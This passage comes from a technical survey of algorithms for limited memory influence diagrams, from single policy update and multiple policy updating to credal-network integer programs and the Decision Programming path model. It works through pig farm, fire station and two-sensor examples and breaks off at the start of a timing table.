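Step 3 is an ordinary probability calculation, which a junction tree can carry out. It takes sums first and a single maximum at the end, so the tree doesn't have to follow the order of events, unlike a strong junction tree. For the pig farm without records, no cluster needs more than three nodes, however many months the problem covers.

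On the pig farm, the random strategy earns 644. Updating the third month's rule raises this to 667, then updating the second month's raises it to 690, and updating the first month's raises it to 727. A second round of updates changes nothing, and a check of all 64 strategies confirms that 727 is the best possible.

In the two-sensor problem, the expected utility is 70 if both operators start with "never fortify". Any change by one operator alone lowers it to 66.5, 63.5 or 60, so the algorithm stops at 70, although the operators could reach 72.6 by changing their rules together.

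Starting from a random strategy avoids this trap. If operator 1 fortifies half the time whatever the reading, operator 2's fortification has an even chance of being the one that cuts the risk sharply. Operator 2 then gains 2.5 by fortifying after a high reading and loses 5 by fortifying after a low one, so operator 2 fortifies only after a high reading. Operator 1's best response is to do the same. The expected utility rises from 63.75 to 67.5 with operator 2's change, and then to 72.6 with operator 1's.

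Random starts don't always work. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) gives the example of a fire station with three units, each of which costs 1 to send out. Sending all three guarantees a success worth 3.5, and sending fewer guarantees a failure worth nothing. The best plan therefore sends all three and earns 0.5. But if each of the other two units goes out with probability 0.5, sending the third brings an expected reward of 3.5/4 = 0.875, which is less than its cost. The algorithm keeps that unit at the station, then does the same with the other two, and finishes with 0.

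The loss can be much larger. If the reward is 500 and all ten units are needed to earn it, sending them all earns 490. From a random start, the expected reward for sending any one unit is 500/512, still below its cost of 1, so the algorithm again finishes with 0.

Mauá and colleagues also measured the errors on random diagrams in which a chain of chance nodes passes through a series of decisions. Single policy update came within 10% of the best expected utility in most of them. With ten decisions and 20 states per node, it fell short by at least 10% in a quarter of the diagrams, and by about 70% in the worst cases.

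### When one pass is enough

For some diagrams the structure alone rules out such traps. Lauritzen and Nilsson call a decision extremal if, once its information state and the chosen alternative are known, what happened at the other decisions gives no further information about the utilities it can affect. Write V(d) for the value nodes downstream of decision d, D for the set of all decisions, and fa for a decision or group of decisions together with their information sets. The condition is then

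$$V(d)\ \perp\ \mathrm{fa}(D\setminus\{d\})\ \mid\ \mathrm{fa}(d)$$

where the symbol ⊥ means that the arrows alone guarantee independence, whatever numbers the tables contain. An extremal decision has a rule that is best no matter what rules the other decisions use. One can find that rule, turn the decision into a chance node and look for the next extremal decision. A diagram is soluble if this can continue until no decisions are left.

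In a soluble diagram, a single pass of single policy update in the right order gives the best strategy, as Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) explain in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*. Every diagram with ordered decisions and perfect recall is soluble by updating the last decision first and working backwards. Some diagrams without perfect recall are also soluble. The 2011 version of *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* describes a game in which players take turns to add a ball to an urn or remove one, and try to leave it empty at the end. If each player sees how many balls are in the urn, no player needs to know the earlier moves. The last player should remove a ball if there is exactly one, so the player before should try to leave exactly one, and so on back to the first.

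The single pass has to begin with a strategy that gives every alternative some probability. In the shared-report problem, operator 2 also sees operator 1's action. If operator 1 starts with "never fortify", operator 2 never sees operator 1 fortify. All replies to that action then look equally good, and operator 2 may choose to do nothing. Operator 1 then has no reason to fortify either, and the pair stays at 70 instead of reaching 75.8. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that two of Zhang and colleagues' earlier results are inaccurate because they do not account for this problem.

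In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the relevance graph, a second graph that contains only the influence diagram's decisions. An arrow joins two decisions if the best rule for one may depend on the rule used at the other. To test whether decision X depends on decision Y in this way, one adds an imaginary node with an arrow into Y, representing the choice of rule there. The best rule at X may depend on the rule at Y if that node can still carry information about a utility downstream of X, given the information and the action at X. If the relevance graph has no cycles, the decisions can be solved one at a time, each after those it depends on.

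In the sensor problem, each operator's best rule depends on the other's, so the relevance graph has a cycle and the diagram is not soluble.

The pig farm fails for a similar reason. The best rule for the third month depends on how likely the pig is to be ill by then, and so on the second month's rule, which in turn depends on what the vet will do in the third. Recording last month's treatment without last month's test result would not break the cycle, because what the vet can infer from the record still depends on last month's rule. A treated pig was probably ill if the vet treats only after positive tests, but the vet can infer nothing from the treatment if every pig gets it.

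Solubility is a guarantee that holds for any numbers, but even without it, particular numbers can make the best rule for a decision independent of the earlier rules. On the pig farm, treating after a positive test is the best rule for the third month whenever the risk of illness before the test is between about 2% and 43%. The earlier rules can only move that risk between 16% and 39%, so the third month's best rule never changes.

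Soluble diagrams are also useful for checking the results of a search. Lauritzen and Nilsson added arrows to the pig farm diagram so that each decision maker would know the pig's true health, test result and treatment from the month before. Nobody could know the true health in practice, but the enlarged diagram is soluble and its best strategy earns 732 kroner. Extra information can't lower the optimum, so a breeder who has found a strategy worth 727 knows that no other can be more than 5 kroner better. Two operators whose search stopped at a strategy worth 70 would know from the shared-report bound of 75.8 that they could gain at most 5.8, but not whether any gain was possible.

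### How hard the general problem is

Computing the expected utility of a given strategy is easy if the diagram has low treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and equals the number of nodes in the largest cluster of the best possible junction tree, minus one. Low treewidth also makes finding the best strategy easy for soluble diagrams, but not for the rest. Mauá and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even if the treewidth is two, no node has more than three states and the graph has no loops when arrow directions are ignored.

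Their proof translates a known hard problem into an influence diagram. Given a list of whole numbers, can one split it into two groups with the same sum? The diagram has a hidden item that starts in state x, y or z with probability 1/3 each. Ending in z is worth 1 and ending elsewhere is worth nothing, and the item never leaves z. Each number in the list gets one decision, made without any information. One alternative may move the item from x to z and the other may move it from y to z, with a higher probability of success for larger numbers. Choosing an alternative for every decision thus divides the numbers into two groups. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the groups, scaled so that they add up to 2, the expected utility is

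$$1-\tfrac13\left(2^{-s_1}+2^{-s_2}\right)$$

This value is largest, at 2/3, when the two groups have equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, putting 3 in one group and 1 and 2 in the other gives 0.667, while the next best division gives 0.658. A fast method for finding the best strategy could therefore also be used to check quickly whether any list divides evenly, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for long lists of very large numbers.

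Whether it is easier to find a strategy that is nearly the best depends on the number of states per node. Mauá and colleagues proved that if this number is unlimited, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a strategy within a factor of 2^θ of the optimum unless P = NP, where θ is the number of probabilities and utilities in the diagram. This holds even for diagrams of bounded treewidth without loops. The sensor problem is far too small for the result to matter, but with its 34 table entries the factor would be 2³⁴, or about 17 billion.

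If both the treewidth and the number of states have fixed limits, good approximation is possible in principle. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) gives a method that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum for any ε above zero. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the diagram and in 1/ε. The method calculates tables for many partial strategies at once. If two tables differ by no more than a small factor in any entry, it keeps only one.

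The polynomial can have a very high degree, though. With at most κ states per node, treewidth ω, n variables and b bits of input, the bound on the number of tables grows like (bn²/ε) to the power κ^ω. This exponent is 9 for three states and treewidth two, and 1,024 for four states and treewidth five. Mauá and colleagues do not expect the method to be practical for reasonably large problems.

The guarantee also applies to utilities measured from the lowest possible value. That value is −30 in the sensor problem, so strategies worth 70 and 72.6 count as 100 and 102.6. A method guaranteed to come within 3% of the optimum could therefore still return "never fortify", the strategy worth 70.

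### Discarding partial strategies

The exact method in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, multiple policy updating, also carries many partial strategies at once, but it drops one only when another is at least as good in every situation. It removes nodes one at a time, as in dynamic programming. When it reaches a decision whose best rule it cannot yet determine, it keeps a separate table for each possible rule. Each table lists what its partial strategy would contribute in each situation the remaining nodes could produce. If no entry in one table is higher than the matching entry in another, the first partial strategy cannot lead to a better plan than the second, so the method deletes it.

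For the fire station, suppose the method has dealt with units 1 and 2 and not yet with unit 3:

| Units 1 and 2 | Value if unit 3 goes | Value if unit 3 stays |
|---|---|---|
| both go | 1.5 | −2 |
| one goes | −1 | −1 |
| both stay | 0 | 0 |

The values exclude the cost of unit 3. Sending one unit is worse than sending none whatever unit 3 does, so the method deletes the two partial strategies that send one unit. It must keep the other two because each is better in one column. Adding unit 3 then gives the optimum of 0.5, which single policy update did not find.

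The comparison doesn't always remove much. The corresponding table for the sensor problem shows what each of operator 1's rules contributes to the expected utility for every reading and action of operator 2:

| Operator 1's rule | High reading, do nothing | High reading, fortify | Low reading, do nothing | Low reading, fortify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never fortify | 26.0 | 22.5 | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| follow sensor | 24.1 | 30.2 | 42.4 | 38.3 |
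| oppose sensor | 24.4 | 23.3 | 39.1 | 33.2 |
| always fortify | 22.5 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 34.0 |

Opposing the sensor is never the best reply to anything operator 2 might do, but it beats following the sensor by 0.3 in the first column and beats never fortifying by 0.8 in the second, so the method has to keep it. The method keeps all four rules, so it compares all 16 strategies.

A decision with a large information set can also have too many possible rules to give each one its own table. A decision with ten alternatives that depends on four nodes with three states each has 10⁸¹ rules. Mauá and colleagues therefore replace it with 81 small decisions, one for each information state, and add chance nodes that select the one that applies. This raises the treewidth by at most three. The number of complete strategies stays the same, but the method can start deleting candidates after choosing an action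 for just a few information states.

The method always finds the optimum if it finishes, but in the worst case it deletes nothing and its running time grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Mauá and colleagues tested it on 1,620 random diagrams with a limit of 12 hours each. It solved about 96% of them, including some with 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies, and never kept more than about a million tables at once in the diagrams it solved. An earlier exact method, based on mixed-integer programming, solved 68% and none with more than 10²⁵ strategies.

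The size of each decision mattered more than the number of decisions. The largest diagrams had 50 decisions, 48 chance nodes and 52 value nodes. When each decision had at most eight combinations of information states and alternatives, the method solved all of these diagrams, in half a second on average. With a limit of 12 combinations, it solved 96% of them, in 29 minutes on average. With a limit of 64, neither method solved any diagram, even those with only ten decisions.

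### Wider searches and branch and bound

When a diagram is too hard for exact methods, changing several rules together can improve on single policy update. Denis Mauá and Fabio Cozman developed fast methods of this kind in 2014 and 2016. Their methods search for a better strategy among those that differ from the current one in at most k rules. With k = 2, a complete search solves the sensor problem from any starting strategy, because it can change both operators' rules at once. The fire station problem needs k = 3, because sending two units is worse than sending none.

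A larger k gives a stronger guarantee but requires more computation. With 50 decisions and four rules for each, there are 150 ways to change one rule, 11,025 ways to change two and 529,200 ways to change three. Mauá and Cozman proved that finding an improvement is W[1]-hard, so the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with k, whatever the method. They therefore search the neighborhood only approximately, which gives up the full guarantee. In their experiments, this approach was faster and more accurate than existing local search methods.

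Khaled, Hansen and Yuan (2013) returned to the decision tree in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*. Their method searches the tree from the root and merges branches that differ only in things the decision maker has forgotten. It computes upper bounds by solving an easier diagram in which every decision maker knows the current state exactly. The method requires that forgotten information is never recalled later, which excludes few realistic problems.

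The method solved a ten-move maze with about 10¹⁵⁶ strategies in 50 minutes. The robot remembers its earlier moves but not its earlier sensor readings. The method also solved random diagrams with up to 10¹⁵² strategies. These numbers are much larger than those for multiple policy updating, but Khaled and colleagues didn't run the two methods on the same diagrams.

The paper also presents a proof that the method finds the optimum, but the proof seems to have a gap for diagrams that are not soluble. It assumes that branches have the same value from the point where they merge. But operator 2's gain from fortifying after a high reading is 6.1 if operator 1 follows the sensor and −3.5 if operator 1 never fortifies, so there is no single value to store and reuse. In such cases the method keeps a separate branch for each of operator 1's actions and picks operator 2's best reply in each. But operator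 2 can't see which action operator 1 took and must reply the same way to both. The paper describes no step that would enforce this.

The same doubt applies to the paper's result for a problem in which two agents must find out which of two doors hides a tiger, and neither knows what the other has heard. Khaled and colleagues report optimal strategies for up to eight stages, twice as many as the earlier provably optimal solution they cite. Unless someone independently checks the expected utilities, it is unclear whether two agents who cannot communicate could carry out those strategies.

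## Uncertain probabilities and the first integer programs, 2007 to 2012

The first exact method for diagrams without perfect recall, later surpassed by multiple policy updating, came from research on a different problem, what to do when the exact numbers in the probability tables are unknown. In the sensor problem, for example, an engineer with little data might know only that the probability of a high load lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

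### Making the unknown number a node

An analyst who can assign probabilities to an unknown number's possible values can add the number to the diagram as another chance node. For example, if both sensors come from one batch, whose accuracy is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0, the new node has arrows to R1 and R2 but none to the decisions, because neither operator can see its value. The enlarged diagram is still an ordinary influence diagram, so the usual methods apply.

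The average accuracy is still 0.8, but following the sensors is now worth 73.2 instead of 72.6. If the accuracy is a, the expected utility of following them is

$$15a^2+10a+55$$

This gives 66.4 for an accuracy of 0.6 and 80 for an accuracy of 1.0, which average 73.2. The squared term appears because both sensors share the same accuracy, so they are more often both right or both wrong. The chance that exactly one is wrong, in which case a single operator fortifies and wastes money, falls from 0.32 to 0.24. If the sensors came from different batches with independent accuracies, the answer would be 72.6 again.

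The new node also makes it possible to calculate the value of learning the accuracy. Operators who knew the accuracy was 0.6 would never fortify and would get 70, while those who knew it was 1.0 would follow the sensors and get 80, for an average of 75. Testing the batch beforehand is therefore worth at most 75 − 73.2 = 1.8 points.

A probability distribution over the probability of a high load is simpler to handle. The expected utility of every strategy is linear in that probability, so only the distribution's mean matters. If every value from 0.3 to 0.8 is equally likely, the operators can use the mean, 0.55.

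In problems with many periods, however, an unknown accuracy that never changes acts as a hidden state, so this approach can make dynamic programming require a great deal of computation.

### How far a number can move

Without any odds, the analyst can still ask how wrong an assumed probability would have to be before the best strategy changed. If p is the probability of a high load, never fortifying is worth 100 − 60p, following the sensors is worth 94 − 42.8p, and always fortifying is worth 70 − 10p. Never fortifying is best up to p = 0.349, following the sensors is best from there to 0.732, and always fortifying is best above that. None of the other 13 strategies is best at any p. The assumed value of 0.5 could therefore be 0.15 too high or 0.23 too low without changing the best strategy.

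Borgonovo and Tonoli (2014), in *Decision-network polynomials and the sensitivity of decision-support models*, show that for all influence diagrams and decision trees, the best expected utility is a piecewise multilinear function of the probabilities and utilities, with one piece for each strategy. Each piece is a straight line in any one input when the others stay fixed, although different inputs may multiply each other. The shared accuracy gave a curve only because it filled entries in two tables, whereas two separate accuracies would appear as a product.

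Two strategies tie where one piece meets the next, and the slope jumps there, in this case from −60 to −42.8 at p = 0.349. An analyst who uses only the slope at p = 0.5 would predict that lowering p to 0.3 adds 8.56 points. It actually adds 9.4, because the operators stop fortifying once p falls below 0.349.

Borgonovo and Tonoli therefore recommend measuring the effect of whole changes in the inputs, first one at a time and then together. In the sensor problem, lowering p to 0.3 adds 9.4, and raising the accuracy of both sensors to 0.9 adds 3.55. Making both changes adds 11.89, which is 1.06 less than the sum, because better sensors add less when high loads are rarer.

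### Choosing without odds

If p could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, the range includes both points at which the best strategy changes, so sensitivity analysis can't settle the matter. The engineer is left with a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions, and needs a rule for choosing. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, compare six such rules. For every strategy in the sensor problem, the worst case is p = 0.8 and the best case is p = 0.3:

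| Strategy | Worst case | Best case | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| never fortify | 52.0 | **82.0** | 67.0 |
| both follow their sensors | 59.8 | 81.2 | **70.5** |
| one follows, the other always fortifies | 60.4 | 73.9 | 67.2 |
| always fortify | **62.0** | 67.0 | 64.5 |

Maximin selects the strategy of always fortifying, which has the best worst case. Maximax selects never fortifying, which has the best best case. A rule that weights the two cases equally selects following the sensors. The interval is so wide that the engineer's attitude to it determines the decision.

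The other three rules return a shortlist. Interval dominance rejects a strategy only if its best case is below another strategy's worst case. The highest worst case is 62 and the lowest best case is 63.1, so all 16 strategies stay on the list. Maximality rejects a strategy if some other one beats it at every p, which leaves five. E-admissibility keeps only strategies that are best for at least one p, which leaves three. In the two strategies that maximality keeps but E-admissibility rejects, one operator follows the sensor and the other always fortifies. At every p, it is better for both operators to follow their sensors or for both to always fortify, but neither alternative is better at every p.

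Kikuti and colleagues tried the rules on the pig farm, with the risk of illness in the first month anywhere from 0 to 50%. For a breeder without records, E-admissibility left only the strategy worth 727 kroner in the original problem, which is best over the entire range. With full records, E-admissibility left seven strategies after about ten minutes of computing. Interval dominance and maximality kept so many partial strategies that the program could not finish.

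Maximin also conflicts with the backward reasoning of dynamic programming, as a simplified version of an example discussed by Kikuti and colleagues shows. A fair coin is tossed, and the player then either takes a sure 0.45 or bets 'yes' or 'no' on an event, winning 1 if the bet is correct. The event's probability is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Dynamic programming starts with the last decision, the one after the toss. At that point either bet might be worth only 0.25, so the maximin choice is the sure 0.45. But a player who plans before the toss to bet 'yes' after heads and 'no' after tails has an expected prize of 0.5, whatever the event's probability.

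### A choice as an unknown probability

In the formula for the sensor problem, the variable h1 is 1 if operator 1 fortifies after a high reading and 0 otherwise. The formula still gives the right expected utility if h1 is instead the probability, from 0 to 1, that operator 1 fortifies after a high reading. An undecided choice is then like an unknown entry in a probability table, except that the operator chooses its value.

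Allowing these intermediate values does not change the maximum expected utility. The expected utility is linear in one operator's probabilities when the other's are fixed, so each operator's probabilities can be moved to 0 or 1 in turn without lowering it. Salo and colleagues also cite the piecewise multilinear form as a foundation of their 2019 model.

De Campos and Ji (2012), in *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities*, used this idea to find optimal strategies. The paper dates from 2008, and 2012 is the year in which it appeared in an online archive. Khaled and colleagues call its method the first exact and general algorithm for limited memory influence diagrams. It translates the diagram into a credal network, which is a network of chance nodes whose tables may contain sets of probabilities:

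1. Rescale the utilities to probabilities of "success", as Shachter and Peot did, and replace each value node by a chance node for that event. In the sensor problem, the optimum of 72.6 becomes 0.789.
2. Replace each decision by a chance node whose probabilities are free to vary, separately for each information state.
3. Find the values of the free probabilities that make success most likely. If there are several value nodes, maximize the sum of their success probabilities.

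A method for the third step already existed. In *Inference in Credal Networks Through Integer Programming*, de Campos and Cozman (2007) looked for the highest or lowest probability that a credal network allows for an event. The extreme value always occurs when every table uses a corner of its credal set, such as p = 0.3 or p = 0.8 in the engineer's interval. But even a network of three nodes, two of which point to the third, has 4¹⁸ combinations of corners, or about 69 billion, if every node has four states and every credal set has four corners.

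Their method goes through the nodes from causes to effects and writes one small equation at each step, which avoids long products. For the sensor problem, the equations reduce to

$$P(\text{success})=\sum_{L}P(L)\sum_{R_1}P(R_1\mid L)\sum_{A_1}z(A_1\mid R_1)\,t(L,A_1)$$

$$t(L,A_1)=\sum_{R_2}P(R_2\mid L)\sum_{A_2}z(A_2\mid R_2)\,P(\text{success}\mid L,A_1,A_2)$$

The auxiliary variable t is the probability of success once the load and operator 1's action are fixed. The last factor in the second equation is a known number, so that equation is linear. The first equation contains eight products of a strategy variable z and an auxiliary variable t. The standard way to replace a product of two binary variables also works when only z is binary. A new variable y stands for each product, with the constraints

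$$0\le y\le z,\qquad t-1+z\le y\le t$$

The result is a mixed-integer linear program for any standard solver.

For uncertain chance nodes, de Campos and Cozman use binary variables to select a corner of each credal set. They tested the method on 20 randomly generated polytrees, which are networks without loops even ignoring the directions of the arrows. The networks had 50 or 100 nodes, of which 15 to 28 were relevant to the question asked. The solver finished all of them, taking between 0.2 seconds and 18 minutes for each. Networks with loops produced much larger programs. One with 37 nodes, 24 of them relevant, needed more than 34,000 continuous variables and 161 binary ones even with two corners per credal set. De Campos and Cozman considered programs of this kind too large to solve exactly.

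### What the programs could solve

De Campos and Ji compared their method with single policy update on random influence diagrams, 30 of each size, and allowed the solver ten minutes per diagram. These are some of the averages:

| Nodes | Decisions | Strategies | Integer program: time | Integer program: maximum error | Single policy update: maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2¹⁷ | 0.7 s | 0 | 0.7% |
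| 70 | 20 | 2⁵⁴ | 125 s | 0 | 3.4% |
| 120 | 25 | 2¹⁰² | 255 s | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 120 | 35 | 2¹²⁰ | 579 s | 6.0% | 11.6% |

Single policy update was much faster, never taking more than 17 seconds on average, but it gives no measure of how far its strategy is from the optimum. With the integer program, someone who stops the solver after ten minutes still gets a usable strategy, and the relaxation gives a limit on how much a better one could add.

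Their other test was an invented military campaign with 11 yes-or-no actions. Winning is worth 1,000, losing is worth −500, and each action succeeds with probability 0.9. Single policy update chose seven actions, with an expected utility of −55.3. It left out a ground attack and three supporting strikes, none of which was worth adding alone. In less than five seconds, the integer program found that taking all 11 actions has an expected utility of 156.4. The problem has only 2,048 strategies, few enough to list, so it shows how badly a local search can fail but is little evidence of how large a problem the integer program can solve.

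Kikuti and colleagues later gave each action a success probability between 0.9 and 1.0. Their maximin method, which makes one decision at a time, also ended at −55.3. Taking all 11 actions guarantees 156.4, since the worst case is the original problem.

De Campos and Ji point out that their program can handle uncertain chance nodes and undecided choices together, with no change to the method. This feature needs care because the solver maximizes over everything left open, so it picks the uncertain probabilities that suit the decision maker best. Kikuti and colleagues note that this is the maximax rule. For the engineer with p between 0.3 and 0.8, the program would set p = 0.3 and return the strategy of never fortifying, which is the opposite of the maximin strategy. Finding a maximin strategy requires maximizing over the choices while minimizing over the unknown probabilities, which a single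 maximization doesn't do.

The integer program solved far fewer diagrams when the tables were larger. In the tests by Mauá and colleagues, it solved 83% of one group of diagrams with ten decisions and 28 chance nodes, in which a chance node and its information set had at most 16 combinations of states. When the limit rose to 64 combinations, it solved 10%. The share solved by multiple policy updating fell only from 100% to 96%.

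### A loose bound and a long chain

Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams*, criticize both the relaxation and the size of these programs. The sensor problem shows how weak the relaxation can be. If operator 1's strategy variables are set to 0.5, every t can be at least 0.5, so each y can be 0.5 too, and the two y's for each load and reading add up to 1. The relaxation therefore gives a success probability of 1 and a utility of 100. This bound adds no information, because 100 is already the highest utility in the table.

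Branching improves the bound slowly. The bound is 81 if operator 1 fortifies after a high reading and 76 if not, both above the optimum of 72.6. Basic branch and bound therefore has to split both parts again, solving seven linear programs in all and examining each of operator 1's four rules.

The bound is loose largely because t is allowed to range from 0 to 1, which acts like a big-M constant that is far too large. Calculating the true range of each t beforehand and using it in the constraints lowers the bound from 100 to 74.1. Even then, the relaxation isn't exact for the shared-report problem, which ought to be easy. The tightened bound there is 76.2, and the optimum is 75.8. Parmentier and colleagues show more generally that the relaxation need not give whole-number solutions even for soluble diagrams.

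Their objection to the size concerns pathwidth, the counterpart of treewidth that measures how far a graph is from being a chain. The number of variables grows exponentially with pathwidth, which is never smaller than treewidth and can be much larger. For example, a tree that keeps branching has treewidth one, but its pathwidth increases without limit as it gets deeper. De Campos and Cozman state that the pathwidth of a polytree can't exceed the largest number of arrows at any node, but deep binary trees are a counterexample. The error has a limited effect, since the pathwidth of a tree grows only with the logarithm of its size.

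De Campos and Cozman used a chain because, if the calculation branched like a junction tree, some equations would multiply two auxiliary variables together. Neither would be binary, so the constraints on y could no longer reproduce the product exactly. The junction tree model of 2019 avoids these products by using the probabilities of whole clusters of nodes as its variables.

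## One variable for every path: the Decision Programming model of 2019

In 2019 Salo and colleagues published a simpler integer program, which they call Decision Programming. The journal version appeared in 2022. The program has one continuous variable for each path, equal to the probability that the path occurs under the chosen strategy. It does not require a junction tree, a fixed order of decisions or perfect recall. The work grew out of research on choosing portfolios of risky projects. An abstract for a January talk, from the Austrian research institute IIASA (2019), presents it as an extension of an earlier portfolio method.

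### Replacing the product

In the expected utility formula, each path contributes U(s) times p(s), times one strategy variable for each decision. For the path in which the load is high, both sensors read high, both operators fortify and the structure stands, the contribution is

$$70\times 0.288\times z_1(\text{fortify}\mid\text{high})\times z_2(\text{fortify}\mid\text{high})$$

A linear program can't contain the product of the two strategy variables, and with ten operators each term would include a product of ten such variables.

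Salo and colleagues developed two earlier versions before the final model. In the first, they multiplied binary variables and converted the products into linear constraints, but the relaxation was too weak for standard solvers. The second follows each path node by node. It starts with a probability of 1 and multiplies by the table entry at each chance node, so the path above has probability 0.5 after the load, 0.4 after the first report and 0.32 after the second. At a decision node, the probability stays the same if the strategy picks the path's alternative and drops to zero otherwise. Four inequalities of the kind de Campos and Ji used for their products express this rule. This version needs a variable for every partial and full path, for a total of 126 in the sensor problem.

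The final model leaves out the partial paths. Because the chance probabilities don't depend on the strategy variables, one can multiply them all beforehand to get p(s). The actual probability of the path, π(s), is then either p(s), if the strategy agrees with the path at every decision, or zero. The complete program is

$$\max\ \sum_{s\in S}\pi(s)\,U(s)$$

$$\sum_{s_j} z(s_j\mid s_{I(j)})=1\quad\text{for every decision } j \text{ and information state } s_{I(j)}$$

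$$0\le\pi(s)\le p(s)\quad\text{for every path } s$$

$$\pi(s)\le z(s_j\mid s_{I(j)})\quad\text{for every path } s \text{ and decision } j$$

$$p(s)-\pi(s)\le\sum_{j\in D}\bigl[1-z(s_j\mid s_{I(j)})\bigr]\quad\text{for every path } s$$

$$z(s_j\mid s_{I(j)})\in\{0,1\}$$

The first constraint makes each decision maker choose exactly one alternative in each information state. The second limits a path's probability to at most p(s). The third sets it to zero if the strategy departs from the path at any decision.

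The fourth constraint puts a lower bound on π(s). Its right-hand side counts the decisions at which the strategy departs from the path. If there are none, π(s) must be at least p(s). If there is at least one, the constraint only requires p(s) − π(s) to be at most 1 or more, which is always true, so it has no effect.

When a path has a positive utility, a maximizing solver raises π(s) to p(s) even without a lower bound. The lower bound is needed for paths with negative utilities, because the solver would otherwise set their π(s) to zero. In the sensor problem, a failure has a utility of −15 after one fortification and −30 after two. Without the lower bounds, the solver would leave these failures out of the expected utility and calculate the best strategy's value as 74.8 instead of 72.6.

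Adding 30 to every utility removes the problem. No path then has a negative utility, so the lower bounds are unnecessary. Every strategy's expected utility rises by 30, so the ranking of strategies stays the same. Salo and colleagues rescale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which has the same effect.

### The program for two sensors

For the sensor problem, a path s consists of the load l, the reports r₁ and r₂, the actions a₁ and a₂, and the state f of the failure node. The program is

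$$\max\ \sum_{s\in S}\pi(s)\,\bigl[U(s)+30\bigr]$$

$$z_i(\text{fortify}\mid r)+z_i(\text{nothing}\mid r)=1\quad\text{for } i=1,2 \text{ and } r=\text{high, low}$$

$$0\le\pi(s)\le P(l)\,P(r_1\mid l)\,P(r_2\mid l)\,P(f\mid l,a_1,a_2)$$

$$\pi(s)\le z_1(a_1\mid r_1),\qquad \pi(s)\le z_2(a_2\mid r_2)$$

It has eight binary variables, 64 continuous ones and four equations. Each path has three upper limits, which makes 192 inequalities. Here are five of the paths, with the values they take when both operators follow their sensors:

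| Load | Reports | Actions | Result | p(s) | Utility + 30 | π(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high, high | fortify, fortify | stands | 0.288 | 100 | 0.288 |
| high | high, high | fortify, fortify | fails | 0.032 | 0 | anything up to 0.032 |
| high | high, low | fortify, nothing | fails | 0.040 | 15 | 0.040 |
| low | low, low | nothing, nothing | stands | 0.320 | 130 | 0.320 |
| low | low, low | fortify, nothing | stands | 0.320 | 115 | 0 |

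The solver returns 102.6 and the strategy of following both sensors. Subtracting 30 gives the familiar 72.6.

The utility in the second row is now zero, so the probability there does not affect the expected utility and can take any value the constraints allow. But an analyst who also wants to limit the probability of failure must keep the lower bounds, or add the equation described below, to ensure that the model calculates the probability of failure correctly.

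If the operators could share their reports before acting, only the strategy variables would change. Each operator would have four information states instead of two, so there would be 16 binary variables, with the same 64 paths and the same values of p(s). The optimum would be 75.8. Salo and colleagues see it as a strength of the model that designers of safety systems can solve it with and without a communication link and compare the gain with the link's cost.

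One can also delete any path whose p(s) is zero. In the sensor problem, this removes the 16 paths that combine a low load with a failure. Deleting impossible paths also restores an advantage that decision trees have over influence diagrams. In the oil problem, the company chooses whether to test, the well is wet or dry, the test result is "wet", "dry" or missing, and the company chooses whether to drill. That makes 24 paths, but the result is missing exactly when there was no test, so only 12 are possible.

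### The probability cut

The linear relaxation of this program is very loose. If every strategy variable is 0.5, the limits π(s) ≤ z have no effect, because no path in the sensor problem has a p(s) above 0.32. Every π(s) can then rise to p(s), even on incompatible paths. In effect, the relaxation includes all four combinations of actions at once, each with its full probability, so the probabilities add up to 4. Subtracting the 30 leaves a value of 345, more than three times the highest utility in the problem.

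Salo and colleagues therefore add an equation that holds for every real strategy, which they call a probability cut:

$$\sum_{s\in S}\pi(s)=1$$

With the cut, the relaxation has to spread a total probability of 1 over the paths, and it begins with the best ones. The paths in which nobody fortifies and the structure stands have a utility of 100 and can take a probability of 0.7. The remaining 0.3 goes to paths in which one operator fortifies and the structure stands, with a utility of 85. The bound is then

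$$0.7\times100+0.3\times85=95.5$$

This is far below 345 but well above the true optimum of 72.6. In the relaxed solution, the structure never fails. Because p(s) is only an upper limit, the relaxation can leave out the unlucky outcomes and shift their probability to lucky outcomes of other actions.

With whole-number strategy variables, this can't happen. The values of p(s) for the paths that agree with a strategy add up to 1, so the cut forces π(s) to equal p(s) for each of those paths. A program that includes the cut therefore needs neither the lower bounds nor the added constant.

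Branching still tightens the bound slowly. When the solver has fixed three of the four choices at "do nothing" and left open only what operator 2 does after a low reading, the best remaining strategy is worth 70, but the bound is still 95.5. The bound exceeds 72.6 whenever even one choice is open, so basic branch and bound solves 31 linear programs and checks all 16 strategies individually. De Campos and Ji's program began with a worse bound, 100, but needed only seven linear programs, because its relaxation is exact once operator 1's rule is fixed. Commercial solvers add many refinements to basic branch and bound, and researchers later tightened the path model's constraints.

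The cut contains every path variable, so including it from the start may slow the solver down, according to gamma-opt's *Decision Model*, part of the documentation for the method's open-source software. Salo and colleagues instead add it as a "lazy constraint". The solver starts without the cut, checks the solutions it finds, and adds the cut only when one of them violates it.

They also suggest a second equation for problems in which every strategy has the same number of possible paths, n. It requires the ratios π(s)/p(s) to add up to n. In the sensor problem n is 12, but the equation leaves the bound at 95.5, because the relaxation can use the eight paths worth 100 and four paths worth 85 with a total probability of exactly 0.3.

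### How long the solver takes

Salo and colleagues tested the model on versions of the monitoring problem with two to nine sensors, each with its own operator. They generated 100 random problems of each size and solved them on a desktop computer with Gurobi, a commercial solver, with a limit of seven hours per problem. The preprint and the journal version report the same average times:

| Sensors | Strategies | Binary variables | Path variables | Seconds without the cut | Seconds with the cut |
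|---|---|---|---|---|---|
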